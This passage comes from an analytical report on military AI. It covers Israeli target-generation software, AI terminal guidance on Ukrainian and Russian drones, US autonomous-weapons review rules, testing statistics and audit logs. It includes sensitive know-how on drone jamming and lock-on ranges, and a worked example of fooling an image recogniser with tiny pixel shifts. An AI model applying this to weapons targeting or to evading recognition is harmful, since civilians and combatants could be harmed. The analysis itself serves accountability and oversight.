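The rate in 2023 was at least twice that of any earlier war, but software probably did not cause the initial jump. The army already had its automated target centre in 2021, when it struck fewer targets a day than in 2012. In the first five days of the 2023 war, before it had approved Lavender's list for general use, it hit 2,687 targets, about 537 a day. Half of those were "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Commanders had also decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target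 in his home, whereas earlier lists had included only a few dozen senior men.

Automation had more effect on how long the bombing could continue. Intelligence officers told +972 that in 2014 and 2021 the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of those with military value within a few weeks. Two of the Post's sources said it began to run out again in 2023, but the Gospel refilled the target bank and the campaign continued without a pause. By mid-December the total exceeded 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

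The officers' accounts suggest that the army used the time it saved to find more targets. One who worked in the targeting division said his superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another told Abraham that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, which seemed serious to him only in retrospect. The target list also grew whenever officers lowered the threshold. Proponents of the technology argue that finding targets faster shortens a war and so reduces deaths, which could happen if an army instead had a fixed list and stopped at the end of it.

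The army could have spent more of the saved time on checking. For example, 100 of the 300 soldiers could have done nothing but review Lavender's names for 12 hours a day.

| Time per name | Hours for 37,000 names | Time for 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | About 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 1.5 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | About 15 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | About 5 months |

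Spending half an hour on every name would have taken about two weeks in a war that was still going on 14 months later, though reviewers had other work and some files would have needed a second look as people moved. An officer who defended the short checks told Abraham that junior militants did not justify the manpower. He was assuming that the person on the screen was a junior militant, which a longer review would have tested.

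## Ukrainian drones that guide themselves to the target

On Ukrainian attack drones that use AI, a pilot usually picks the target and software flies the last stretch, whereas in Gaza software proposed targets and people approved them. Supporters of the Ukrainian approach say it lets soldiers with little training hit targets that only expert pilots could hit before.

### The last few hundred metres

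Most of these drones are small quadcopters carrying explosives. The pilot steers by watching video from a camera on the front, so they are called first-person-view (FPV) drones. Video and steering both need a radio link, which often fails close to the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews, with evidence mostly from 2024, reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

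Terminal guidance, which Ukrainians also call last-mile navigation or target lock, lets a drone finish its attack without its link to the pilot. With VGI-9, a widely used system, the pilot enters a PIN before the mission and flies towards the target area by hand, watching a display of signal quality. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is past the jamming. When the pilot sees a target and locks on to it, the software takes over. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for instance to aim at a tank's thinnest armour.

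A competing module from the company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch, and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then tracks the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. This also removes the delay in the radio link, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. In that time a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres, so a pilot steering by delayed video aims at where the truck was, not where it is.

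The arrangement is control by consent until lock-on. If the link fails after that, nobody can stop the attack. Litnarovych (2026) describes the guided phase as the final several hundred metres, while CSIS reports that target-recognition software typically locks on from about one kilometre. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 300 metres in 12 seconds and a kilometre in 40. In that time a soldier might surrender, a civilian might walk up to the vehicle, or the tracker might switch to a similar object nearby. Locking on from further away protects the drone better against jamming, but it lengthens the period in which the pilot may be unable to correct a mistake.

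### Drones that look for their own targets

A person selects the target of a target-lock drone after launch, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon as defined earlier, though manufacturers and journalists often call it one. Developers of the Russian Tyuvik drone, for example, say it can strike autonomously, but the Institute for the Study of War explains that Russian operators determine the targets first.

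There is fairly good evidence from 2026 that Russia has also used drones that choose their own targets. On 6 July a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone was aiming at fuel tanks but hit a nearby building. Ukrainian investigators found the wreck in unexpectedly good condition. It had no radio transmitter and carried a small Nvidia computer capable of running image-recognition models.

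The missing transmitter suggests that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. The software is better evidence, because investigators found in it a model trained to recognise several kinds of civilian target, including fuel tanks and petrol stations. They could reconstruct what the software did because the Russians had not encrypted it. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

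All of this comes from Ukrainian investigators and from experts who examined the wreck, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The attack also still involved human decisions. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed the drone before it attacked, and somebody had chosen what the model should look for. The deaths may have resulted from a guidance fault rather than misidentification, if the software recognised the fuel tanks correctly but the drone flew into the wrong building.

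The evidence about Ukraine's own drones is less consistent. An unnamed defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, attack drones with a range of over 200 kilometres, in the three months before September, and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area and let AI direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (quoted in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Used this way, the Hornet would be an autonomous weapon.

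Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses battlefield lessons for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, gives a different account. He told Business Insider that the Hornet stays connected to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal and uses target lock when a steep dive breaks the connection. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported him as saying that all systems now in the field still largely have a human in the loop. Brown may be describing what the Hornet can do and Zhluktenko how crews normally use it. Janes' figure doesn't settle this, because "AI guidance and targeting" could cover both practices.

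UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who describes an intermediate case in which the operator guides the drone to the right area and the drone searches for a target itself if it loses contact. A crew that expects to approve the target could therefore end up using an autonomous weapon if the link fails. Finding out how often this happens would require each drone's log of when it lost contact and when it chose its target. The expert also warns that a system error during a 200-kilometre flight could make the drone act against its intended purpose and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

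### What the hit rates measure

The figures that people quote most often come from the CSIS interviews.

| Kind of flight | Share that succeed | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most small FPV drones | 10 to 15% | Front-line operators |
| Flights by highly skilled pilots | 30 to 50% | Front-line operators |
| Drones without autonomous navigation | around 10 to 20% | Several military organisations and companies |
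| Drones with autonomous navigation | around 70 to 80% | Several military organisations and companies |

CSIS summarises the improvement as three to four times, but its own ranges imply between 3.5 times (from 20 to 70 per cent) and eight times (from 10 to 80 per cent). Interviewees also said that destroying a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the percentages, since a crew with a 12 per cent success rate needs about eight attempts on average. But the interviewees could have worked out the number of drones from the percentages, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

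Agreement among several organisations is stronger evidence than one manufacturer's claim. But the companies sell guidance modules and the military units want money and equipment, so both have a reason to report good results. None of these figures comes from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. Crews may also save guided drones for clear weather and large vehicles, which would raise the rate for guided drones even if the software made no difference.

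The interviewees' success rate of 70 to 80 per cent may cover all drones launched or only those that got close enough to lock on. An attack succeeds only if the drone reaches the area, the crew finds a target and the final approach works. If 75 per cent of all drones launched succeed, at least 75 per cent must get through the first two stages. If only 15 per cent succeed without guidance under the same conditions, at least four in five of those that reach the final approach must fail there. That is possible where jamming is heavy around the target. Aids such as cruise control complicate the calculation, because they also help earlier in the flight.

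A hit does not always destroy the target either. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank but may miss its weak point. In an invented example, expert pilots hit with 40 per cent of their drones and destroy the tank in half of those hits, while guided drones hit 75 per cent of the time and destroy it in a quarter of those hits. The experts then destroy 20 tanks per 100 drones and the guided drones about 19.

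Pilots disagree about how good the technology is. A pilot known as Mex, of the 58th brigade, told Reuters in November 2025 that his crew could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away without the extra guidance. Bohdan, a pilot whose unit in the 110th brigade tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving targets such as a vehicle on uneven ground. VGI-9 can supposedly hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. A fast target on a smooth road may be easier to hit than one bouncing across a field, and the pilots were probably using different products.

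Flight counts are even less informative about accuracy. The maker of the Bumblebee, another self-guiding quadcopter, recorded more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, according to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*. In the attack the article describes, two other pilots had already failed with ordinary drones because of jamming. The Bumblebee lost contact near the ground but still hit the warehouse where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. It exploded against an outer wall, and it is unclear whether anyone inside was hurt. The attack shows that guidance can work after manual flight fails, but in statistics it would count simply as a success.

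### Which skills the software replaces

CSIS reports, citing a conversation with a Ukrainian military instructor, that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. ZIR System, which makes a target-recognition kit, also says one day is enough for the basics. These times cover only the use of the guidance, not the other skills a drone crew needs.

The software replaces a difficult skill. An FPV pilot controls tilt, turn and power by hand, with no automatic stabilisation, and must predict where a moving target will be when the drone arrives. A pilot chasing a vehicle from behind has some time to react, but a vehicle crossing the drone's path keeps sliding out of the picture. Pilots once needed extensive flight practice, much of it to handle the last seconds before impact.

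Before lock-on, the crew still has to choose a route where hills won't block the signal, read the jamming display and decide when to switch to cruise control. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, when he commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukraine's own jamming frequently interfered with its drones. The crew then has to find a target and confirm what it is. In the Bumblebee attack, a navigator compared the video with a digital map and confirmed the building before the pilot locked on.

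Recognition software is starting to take over part of the search for targets. One soldier told Radio Svoboda that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it when the operator may not have seen it. This helps the operator find an object but helps much less with deciding whether to attack it. ZIR System's model can recognise infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, but a minivan's shape does not show whether soldiers or a family are inside. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that such software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does.

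The Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route by itself, but in the CSIS account its final approach was mainly manual. Euromaidan Press (2026) cites the defence ministry as saying that some newer long-range drones switch to autonomous control for that phase. These newer drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored images. Somebody still has to plan the flight, and a long-range route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. One Lyutyi operator said that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages, written by people he doesn't know.

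The benefit of guidance to a novice depends on these other skills. The invented example below assumes that novices reach and identify a target in 50 per cent of their flights and experts in 80 per cent, and that guidance makes both groups equally good at the final approach.

| Invented case | Reaches and identifies target | Final approach works | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, manual | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
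| Expert, manual | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Novice, guided | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Expert, guided | 80% | 90% | 72% |

The guided novice does slightly better than the unguided expert, which is roughly what supporters claim. But the guided expert does much better than either, and the gap between novice and expert remains about 27 percentage points. An army that cut all training to one day in response would lose most of that advantage. It would also have more pilots who are bad at recognising targets but, with guidance, hit what they aim at.

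The claim is probably right about flying, but it is too broad to apply to all of a crew's work. Stronger evidence would come from a test in which novices and experts use the same guided drones on a range with jamming and decoys, and testers record wrong targets as well as hits.

### The people behind a two-person crew

The Bumblebee's pilot and navigator were only part of the team. A reconnaissance drone had spotted the Russians, and another drone filmed the explosion, so at least one other crew was probably involved. Technicians also have to assemble and test drones, fit the explosives, charge batteries and repair damage. Fitting ZIR System's kit to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month, because each design needs manual adjustments.

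Analysts and software teams work further back. Avengers, a volunteer group that became part of the defence ministry, builds collections of labelled pictures for training models. The ministry didn't have enough staff to label all the pictures, so volunteers and companies helped. On VEZHA, the military's video-streaming system, several people can watch one drone's video and log what they see. In 2024, people still did most of this analysis.

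Automation has cut some of these jobs. Griselda is a system that transcribes and searches intercepted Russian calls. Oleksiy Teplukhin, who founded the company behind it, estimates that it reduces the labour needed by 99 per cent. The CSIS study's summary repeats his estimate as a finding, although he is assessing his own product. The estimate presumably leaves out the people who build and correct the system, as the count of 20 people for Maven apparently did.

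American experience with larger drones is a reason to count everyone involved, not just the operators. A pilot and a sensor operator fly a Reaper from the ground. Keeping one over an area day and night takes several shifts of these pairs, another crew near the runway for take-off and landing, mechanics, and analysts to watch the video. Around 2011 the US Air Force put the total at roughly 170 people for the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor. That number doesn't apply to an FPV drone, which flies for minutes and usually doesn't return, but in both cases the crew at the controls is a small part of the workforce.

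For Ukraine, the main question is how the total number of people needed changes with scale. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. If a two-person crew flies 100 drones a month, that takes 2,000 crews, or 4,000 people. If each drone takes one hour to prepare, the workshops need another 200,000 hours a month, or about 1,000 people working 200 hours each. If guidance makes each drone five times as likely to hit, Ukraine could get the same number of hits with 800 people in crews and 200 in workshops. A few hundred extra programmers and labellers would reduce that saving only slightly.

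These crew and workshop figures are invented. An outnumbered army would have good reason to keep all 5,000 people and seek five times as many hits. UNIAN's summary of Business Insider says Ukraine aims to let a smaller force match Russia, partly by having one person run many systems. Guidance may therefore greatly reduce the labour per hit without releasing anyone from service.

### Filmed hits, points and training footage

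Front-line units can talk fairly directly to the people who make their drones. ZIR System asks new pilots what they find difficult and changes its product. The American company Skydio made a drone, the X2, that used fixed radio frequencies, which Russian jammers easily blocked, and it got a bad reputation among Ukrainian troops. Skydio staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop a new model that resists jamming. As with Maven, engineers learned about faults by meeting the users and could then fix them.

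Video is also part of the feedback loop. Avengers first trained its models on footage from roadside cameras. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and the fighting settled into front lines, those models became less useful, so the team switched to drone footage. It keeps a separate set of test images, with tanks under bushes, nets and camouflage, so that a model cannot score well just by memorising its training pictures. Approved companies may train models on selected footage inside the ministry's protected system.

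The government also awards points to units for hits they can prove on video, and units exchange the points for drones and other equipment. Under rates publicised in spring 2025, a unit earned 40 points for destroying a tank, 20 for damaging one and six for killing a soldier. The scheme gives units a strong reason to film their attacks and upload the results, which helps commanders see what works. It also sends equipment to units that have shown they can use it.

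But the scheme rewards units for what a camera can show, so a unit in fog or under heavy jamming may do useful work and earn little. Self-guiding drones make this problem worse. They are most valuable when the video link fails, but the pilot's recording then ends before impact. Proving the result requires a second drone, with its own crew, to watch the strike.

Records of failed attacks are easier to lose than records of hits. Suppose that 100 guided drones attack and 60 hit their targets. Other drones film 60 of the attacks, including 50 of the hits. The success rate in the recordings is 83 per cent, although the true rate is 60 per cent. A developer who trains or tests only on those recordings will also have few examples of the conditions in which drones disappeared. Developers could correct the rate by logging every launch, including those with no known result, but they couldn't tell from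 the log why each drone was lost.

The video may also fail to reveal a wrong identification, because it can show that a drone hit a van but not who was in it. If a reviewer accepts the van as military, the unit gets its points, and the picture may enter the training data as a correct example. The next model then learns the mistake, and test footage labelled in the same way will not reveal it. Correcting it requires information from other sources, such as a visit to the site, an intercepted message or a report from the victim's family, which Ukrainian units can seldom get behind enemy lines.

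In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had the wreck, the software and the names of the dead. The drone's makers probably had less information, because a drone without a transmitter sends no data back. Unless another drone filmed the strike, they would have learned what it hit only if the news reported it.

### One supervisor, several drones

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists the New York Times report on the Zaporizhzhia drone among its documents for the record. Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that a person supervising several systems may not have time to intervene. Other witnesses also warned that human approval alone may not amount to control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move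 faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Simple arithmetic supports Mysyshyn. Suppose one operator watches five drones that reach their targets at random times within five minutes, and each needs a final look during its last 20 seconds. The chance that at least two of these periods overlap is 1 − (1 − 4 × 20/300)⁵, or about 79 per cent. With ten drones, an overlap is practically certain. The operator can sometimes manage two quick checks when periods overlap, but a doubtful target that needs a longer look will take attention from the next one.

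Commanders could reduce the overlap by spacing out launches or making drones circle until the operator answers. Circling drains the battery and exposes the drone to fire, so units under pressure would be tempted to let the attack proceed by default, which would turn control by consent into control by exception. This argument applies more to future drones than to most of those in use. In the CSIS study, Ukrainian swarms, in which drones coordinate with each other, were still small experiments. *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* (Gatopoulos and Arhirova) reports that Danylo Tsvok, a senior Ukrainian AI official, says full integration of AI across the battlefield may be several years away.

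Once the link is gone, an operator cannot stop even a single drone, so reducing the number of drones per person would not help. Control then depends on what people decided before launch: where the drone may search, which objects it may attack, and what it does if it finds none. Testing and legal review would have to cover those settings as well as the drone.

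## How automated weapons are tested, reviewed and recorded

Once a drone loses its link, people control it only through what they tested, approved and set before launch. The main US rules for these preparations are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive sets fairly demanding requirements for weapons, but much of the software that now shapes firing decisions falls outside it.

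### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use. It does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber tools, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or autonomous systems that are not weapons.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Software may still find, identify and rank those targets, and steer the missile on its final approach. The operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular column of tanks, but not a general class of target. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if its crew sends it to attack that column, but autonomous if they tell it to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds.

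The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less firm for munitions that lock on after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely only the selected target will be in the seeker's view. Those tactics can fail, as they apparently did when a Patriot interceptor hit a Navy jet in 2003.

The table applies the 2023 text to systems like those described in earlier sections, as if the US military were about to field them.

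| System | Category | Senior review | Testing under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a target the pilot locked on to | Semi-autonomous | No | Yes |
| Gun that automatically shoots down missiles near a crewed base, with a supervisor | Autonomous, but exempt | No | Yes |
| The same gun, firing automatically at people | Autonomous | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area for vehicles and attacks them | Autonomous | Yes | Yes |
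| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Probably not a weapon system | No | No |

The last row shows why the directive has had little to do with Maven, where an officer selects the target and a separate weapon hits it. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat such a software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That change alone would not trigger senior review under the 2023 definitions, because a kill chain in which an operator selects each target would be semi-autonomous. But the testing rules would apply, as would a requirement that the display give operators clear feedback on the system's status. That requirement might have led someone to ask whether Maven's users could see how old a record was.

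### Two approvals and a waiver

Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. They check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator. The officials also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

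Testers then examine the hardware and software, and run realistic trials against opponents who use countermeasures. They have to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and show that the developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct faults that crews find in service.

The weapon needs the three approvals again before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. This time the officials check the test results, the crews' training, the final legal review and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service.

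The exemptions in the table apply only to this senior review. Officials must record why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, and commanders may not use the weapon in ways the exemption does not cover. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate chapter on testing.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how well senior review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that no weapon was known to have gone through it as of 2019, and called the 2023 version of the policy an inadequate response to the risks. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the new version's flow chart and working group of officials would help developers through the process but add no major new limits. In October 2023 the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) about reviews of particular weapons. The lack of known reviews could mean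 that nobody had proposed such a weapon, that developers kept their designs inside the exemptions, or that the approvals were secret.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the President issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026. Public reporting does not settle whether the Pentagon issued the update, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

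The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers. It also requires standard methods for testing military AI within 120 days and calls for plans for an AI test range. A faster process with better test methods could be an improvement, depending on which tests officials drop.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the timetable. In a letter of 12 June, reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then close their bases or airspace to American forces. He added that an enemy who knew this would have reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had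 any staff working on civilian harm.

Reviewing the rules every year could make them better suited to software that changes monthly. It could also make them less stable, since a weapon that takes four years to develop might pass its first approval under one version of the rules and its second under another.

### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but the directive requires similar reviews, including when a military service modifies an existing weapon. Each state reviews its own weapons by its own procedure and need not publish the result.

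Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether it causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at fighters rather than at everyone nearby. For a rifle, the answer seldom changes. When software picks the target, the answer to the second question depends on how often the software confuses fighters with civilians, and in what surroundings. The lawyers need test results to judge that, because a description of the weapon isn't enough. For example, a weapon that is lawful against ships on the open sea could be unlawful in a harbour full of fishing boats.

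The phrase "means or method of warfare" is also broader than "weapon". A state could reasonably read it to include software that proposes targets, even though the American directive probably does not cover such software. But reviewing the software would not replace the separate duty to verify each target before a strike.

Speed is also a difficulty. The Pentagon's counter-drone memo, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, sets a ten-day target for legal reviews, counted from the day the reviewers receive the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough if the test data are complete, but it is a long time for software that changes constantly. Maven went through 62 changes in ten months, and reviewing them one after another at ten days each would have taken 620 days. Two or three teams working in parallel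 could have kept up, and many of the changes presumably raised no legal question, but somebody would have had to identify the ones that did.

### Why learning systems need more auditing

An auditor can read the invented Aegis rule from earlier, which treats a track as hostile only within 40 miles, test it with tracks at 39 and 41 miles, and be fairly sure what happens at 20. A learned image recogniser has millions of numbers set by training instead of a readable rule, and its behaviour depends on the pictures it learned from. If it does badly in snow, as Maven's reportedly did, an auditor couldn't discover this by inspecting the software.

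Small changes to a picture can also change what a recogniser reports. Suppose a very simple recogniser multiplies each of a picture's 10,000 brightness values, which run from 0 to 1, by a learned weight. It adds up the results and reports a tank if the total is above zero. Some weights are positive and some negative, their average size is 0.01, and a picture of a tank scores 0.6. Someone then shifts every brightness value by 0.01, too little for a person to notice, in whichever direction lowers the total. Each shift lowers the total by 0.0001 on average, so all 10,000 lower it by 1. The score drops to −0.4, and the recogniser no longer reports a tank.

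If the shifts had been random, most would have cancelled out and the score would typically have moved by about 0.01, a hundredth as much. So a recogniser can pass many tests with ordinary noise and still fail against an opponent who knows how it works. Real recognisers are more complicated than this example, and an enemy has to use paint and netting instead of changing pixels, which is harder. Still, this weakness makes the directive's requirement for trials against adaptive opponents more important for learning systems than for a fixed rule.

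Retraining a model makes its earlier test results less reliable, because retraining can change the model's answer to any picture, not just the kind the developers wanted to fix. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 test pictures right before retraining and 960 after. It may have corrected 40 old mistakes and made 30 new ones. If all 30 are ambulances that it now labels as military trucks, the model has become much more dangerous even though its score rose. An auditor would have to compare the two versions picture by picture to notice the new mistakes.

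Fixed software can also go wrong after an update, and no one person can read all the code in a system like Aegis. But engineers can usually see which lines have changed and which functions use them, and concentrate their tests there. They have much less guidance on where to test a retrained model. The directive requires testing after changes to make sure that "critical safety features" have not got worse. It requires a new senior review only if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved, and it doesn't define that term.

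### Three thousand trials without a failure

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Suppose that an army wants to be confident that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

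*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total to make the same claim, and if two fail, about 6,300.

A good weapon may fail such a test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, twice as good as the army asked for, would have a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about one in four. Testers who want to pass good weapons reliably therefore need to allow some failures and run many more trials.

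The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test. If 60 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow, 60 successes there show only that the failure rate in snow is below about 4.9 per cent. Getting the same assurance for each of desert, snow, forest, town and night would take about 15,000 trials. The trials also have to be independent, and 3,000 frames from one video of one tank are closer to a single trial than to 3,000.

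Testing a weapon with 3,000 live shots at $1 million each would cost $3 billion, and a service that retrained its model every month would have to spend that again after each retraining. A computer that runs one simulated trial a second would finish 3,000 in 50 minutes. Simulation is therefore the only practical way to run so many trials, but any claim based on them depends on how closely the simulation resembles war, and only a smaller number of live trials can show that.

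A small test can show that a system is bad. If a recogniser misses tanks 40 per cent of the time, as the 2024 figures for Maven suggest, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right. A small team with a few dozen labelled pictures could have found the problem in an afternoon. Proving that a good system is good enough is expensive, but tests like this are cheap, so lack of money is a poor excuse for skipping them.

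### Testers and the demand for speed

The directive gives several testing duties to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created to judge weapons independently of the people who buy them. The office sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes and decides what data the services must collect once a weapon is in use.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, roughly half its previous size. He said an internal review had found redundant work. The services' own test agencies run most of the trials, so the cut did not halve the amount of testing, but it left fewer people outside the services who can read a test plan and object to it. Learning systems add to these reviewers' work because each substantial retraining creates a new version to evaluate.

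Meanwhile the pressure to move faster has grown. The department's January 2026 AI strategy is meant to speed up AI adoption across the Pentagon (ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*). When Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September, he said that the pace of war was changing faster than "the process to support it" (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A Senate bill would set up a similar command with its own operational test authority (The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Testers inside such a command would understand the weapons and hear about faults quickly, but they would work for a commander who wanted the weapons in service.

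The reply to critics is that slow testing kills people too. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". This is a serious argument, as an invented example shows. Drones attack a base twice a month and kill one soldier each time, and a new weapon would stop half the attacks. If the army spent six more months testing the weapon, six more soldiers would die. If those tests would remove a 5 per cent risk of shooting down a helicopter with four people aboard, they would save 0.2 lives on average, and the army should field the weapon now. If the base is beside an airport and the same fault could hit an airliner carrying 150 people, the tests would save 7.5 lives on average, and the army should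 finish them first.

Hegseth's September memo partly addresses this through interim approvals, which officials are to grant when tests indicate low or manageable risk. An official could let the remote base use the weapon at once and make the base by the airport wait. The memo also requires services to reuse each other's test results and not to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless something material has changed. This saves time at little risk if the surroundings are similar, but safe results in the desert are weak evidence that a weapon will be safe in a city.

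The memo also makes it harder to refuse a request than to approve one. It requires a written explanation for a denial, and requesters who hear nothing for 30 days are to notify Hegseth's office. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo on 10 November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

### What a log has to contain

Tests before use cannot find every fault, so investigators also need records of how weapons perform in service. Without the Vincennes's data recordings, Fogarty would have had only the crew's mistaken testimony.

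For software that recommends targets, a useful log has to link the whole chain for each target.

| Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Images and database records used, with their dates | Whether the software worked from old or wrong information |
| Version and settings of each model, such as the score threshold | Whether testers had approved that version |
| The recommendation, its score and the options ranked below it | What the software proposed and what it pushed down the list |
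| What the reviewer's screen showed, including warnings, and what the reviewer opened | What the reviewer could have known |
| Who approved or refused, when, and why | How much checking took place |
| The order to fire and later findings about the target | Whether the recommendation was right |

One recommendation may depend on several models. Wood and colleagues describe how modern systems can use separate models for images, intercepted speech and text. A language model can also write the briefing. Investigators need to know which version of each model the system used. They also need the original output, because a language model can give a different answer when asked the same question again.

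Storage isn't much of an obstacle to keeping detailed logs. At 100 megabytes per target, a day's log of 5,000 targets takes up half a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Secrecy and the fear that a log will be used as evidence against the people in it are better reasons for caution.

The directive calls for auditable technology and for data from weapons in service, but leaves the details to the test office. The Pentagon's guidance for software teams is more specific. It took effect on 8 September 2026 and requires teams to record the models, versions and important datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Similar records would be useful in a targeting cell, but the guidance applies only to software development and doesn't require a record of what an officer saw before a strike.

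War on the Rocks uses the 2021 drone strike in Kabul to argue for such records. Reviewers of that strike reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, and armies use such reviews to improve their procedures. If software nominates a target and no one can trace how, the next reviewers will be unable to reconstruct that part of the decision.

Hehir (2026) claims in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when people pressed the United States about strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. The article is an opinion piece in favour of binding rules and gives no date, official or quotation for the reply, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

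If the Pentagon did say this, the reason may be that the records don't exist, or that they exist but don't show which detections came from software. That detail could easily be lost in a system like Maven once an analyst has confirmed a detection, and Israeli commanders reportedly had the same problem with their intelligence reports. Or the information may have sat in several databases and nobody wanted to spend weeks piecing it together. Investigators need to know what the software contributed to each target, so a simple "AI used" label would not help much, because in 2026 it would apply to nearly all of them.

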